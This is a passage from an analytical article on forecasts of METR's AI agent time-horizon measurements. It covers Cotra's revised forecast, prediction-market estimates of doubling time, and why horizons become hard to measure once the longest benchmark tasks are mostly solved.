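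The immediate reason was Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model could solve most of the suite's longest software tasks at least some of the time. She found it implausible that, after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. She also cited agents that had written a browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

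She also argued that longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can hardly share the job of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. But they can share a month-long project, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If this pattern held without limit, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying out the parts.

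Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. A colleague at METR proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team needs rather than one person. The two measures have been similar for METR's tasks so far, but they could soon diverge. Horizons measured in one person's time would then grow faster and faster even if the underlying difficulty rose steadily. The argument is plausible, but METR's current tasks are mostly too short to test it.

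Cotra worked at METR by the time she revised her forecast. This presumably gives her a better view of the tasks, but she isn't independent of the organisation whose measurements would test the forecast. The two forecasts also concern different quantities. In January she predicted the number METR would report, whereas the revised figure of 100 hours is what METR would find if it could measure such a long horizon, which she thinks it might struggle to do.

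Cotra's forecasts for 2025 are some evidence that she doesn't generally forecast too low. She overestimated scores on most benchmarks, although her forecast of $17 billion for AI companies' revenue was far too low.

### The 80% horizon and the rate of growth

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, assuming a doubling every seven months, METR's original long-run rate. This forecast will probably be too low, because a new model needs to improve on Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes by only about 10% to reach it.

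Claude Mythos Preview's jump was hard to predict from the models before it. According to METR's current values, as relayed by Metavert, the 80% horizon is about 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, 66 for GPT-5.2 and 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon barely moved. GPT-5.2's 66 minutes almost exactly matches the 60 to 65 minutes that the *AI 2027* model implied for the end of 2025.

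AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, asked for the doubling time directly. On 8 March, the matching Manifold market had a median of about 3.9 months. Its traders expected the fast pace to continue, unlike most forecasters of the horizon's length, but they already knew about Claude Opus 4.6. One of them calculated that the survey's method would give 3.7 months if METR never published another value, so the median stayed close to what existing data showed.

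Traders gave 18% to a doubling time below three months, up from about 7% in trades that appear to date from January. One trader calculated that a doubling time of three months would require a horizon of about 85 hours by late November, which is Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes doubled four times. METR's enlarged suite couldn't measure a horizon that long reliably. If the last record is only a lower bound, the fitted line gives only an upper bound on the doubling time, which may not be enough to resolve a market with half-month ranges.

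### What happens when the long tasks run out

METR needs tasks around the horizon that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond them, and a few results determine where. For example, rearranging METR's curve gives the horizon of an agent that solves a share p of its 16-hour tasks:

h = 16 hours · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

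Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons, 12 hours and 70 minutes, correspond to a slope of about β = 0.6. The results below use that slope.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h |
| 60% | 31 h |
| 70% | 66 h |

Succeeding on two more tasks out of 20, or ten percentage points, doubles the horizon. Results on shorter tasks also constrain the fitted curve, but they can't show whether it keeps the same shape beyond the longest tasks. METR therefore warns against values above 16 hours, and its figure for Claude Mythos Preview can't be used to distinguish Cotra's first forecast from her second. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

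In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects that the problem exists only because 50% is such a low bar. He says METR's tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% success, and even more at 95%. He is right about the 80% horizon, which at 3 hours 6 minutes is well within the suite's range. The problem therefore affects the Forecasting Research Institute's question less than the markets on the 50% horizon.

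However, METR says that measuring a time horizon at a 99% success rate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Adding longer tasks makes the outcome depend on which ones METR chooses. According to Redwood Research, agents have a 50% horizon around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of four. On such tasks, an agent can write its own tests and keep improving the program until it passes them, so a single mistake rarely ruins the result. But on typical internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

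A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, more than the record rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. These are one forecaster's estimates, and METR is unlikely to add only the kind of task that is easiest to check. But METR reports that even the January change of suite lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

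Kinniment and colleagues write in METR's November update that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

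Some critics expect the gap between benchmarks and real work to widen. Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on the day of METR's update, that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations imply. This limits what a 24-hour forecast can tell us about jobs, but it doesn't change how to score the forecast.

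Most of the forecasts for the end of 2026 remain open until 31 December, and their rules differ on how to handle a new task suite. METR's staff made their forecasts on the condition that METR would report something analogous to its 2025 measure. You's market can be cancelled if METR stops publishing a headline result and its new evaluations are too different to compare. Cotra's January forecast allowed for somewhat different tasks, so a new headline value could still settle it. Her revised forecast will have a clear outcome only if METR has enough tasks that take around 100 hours.
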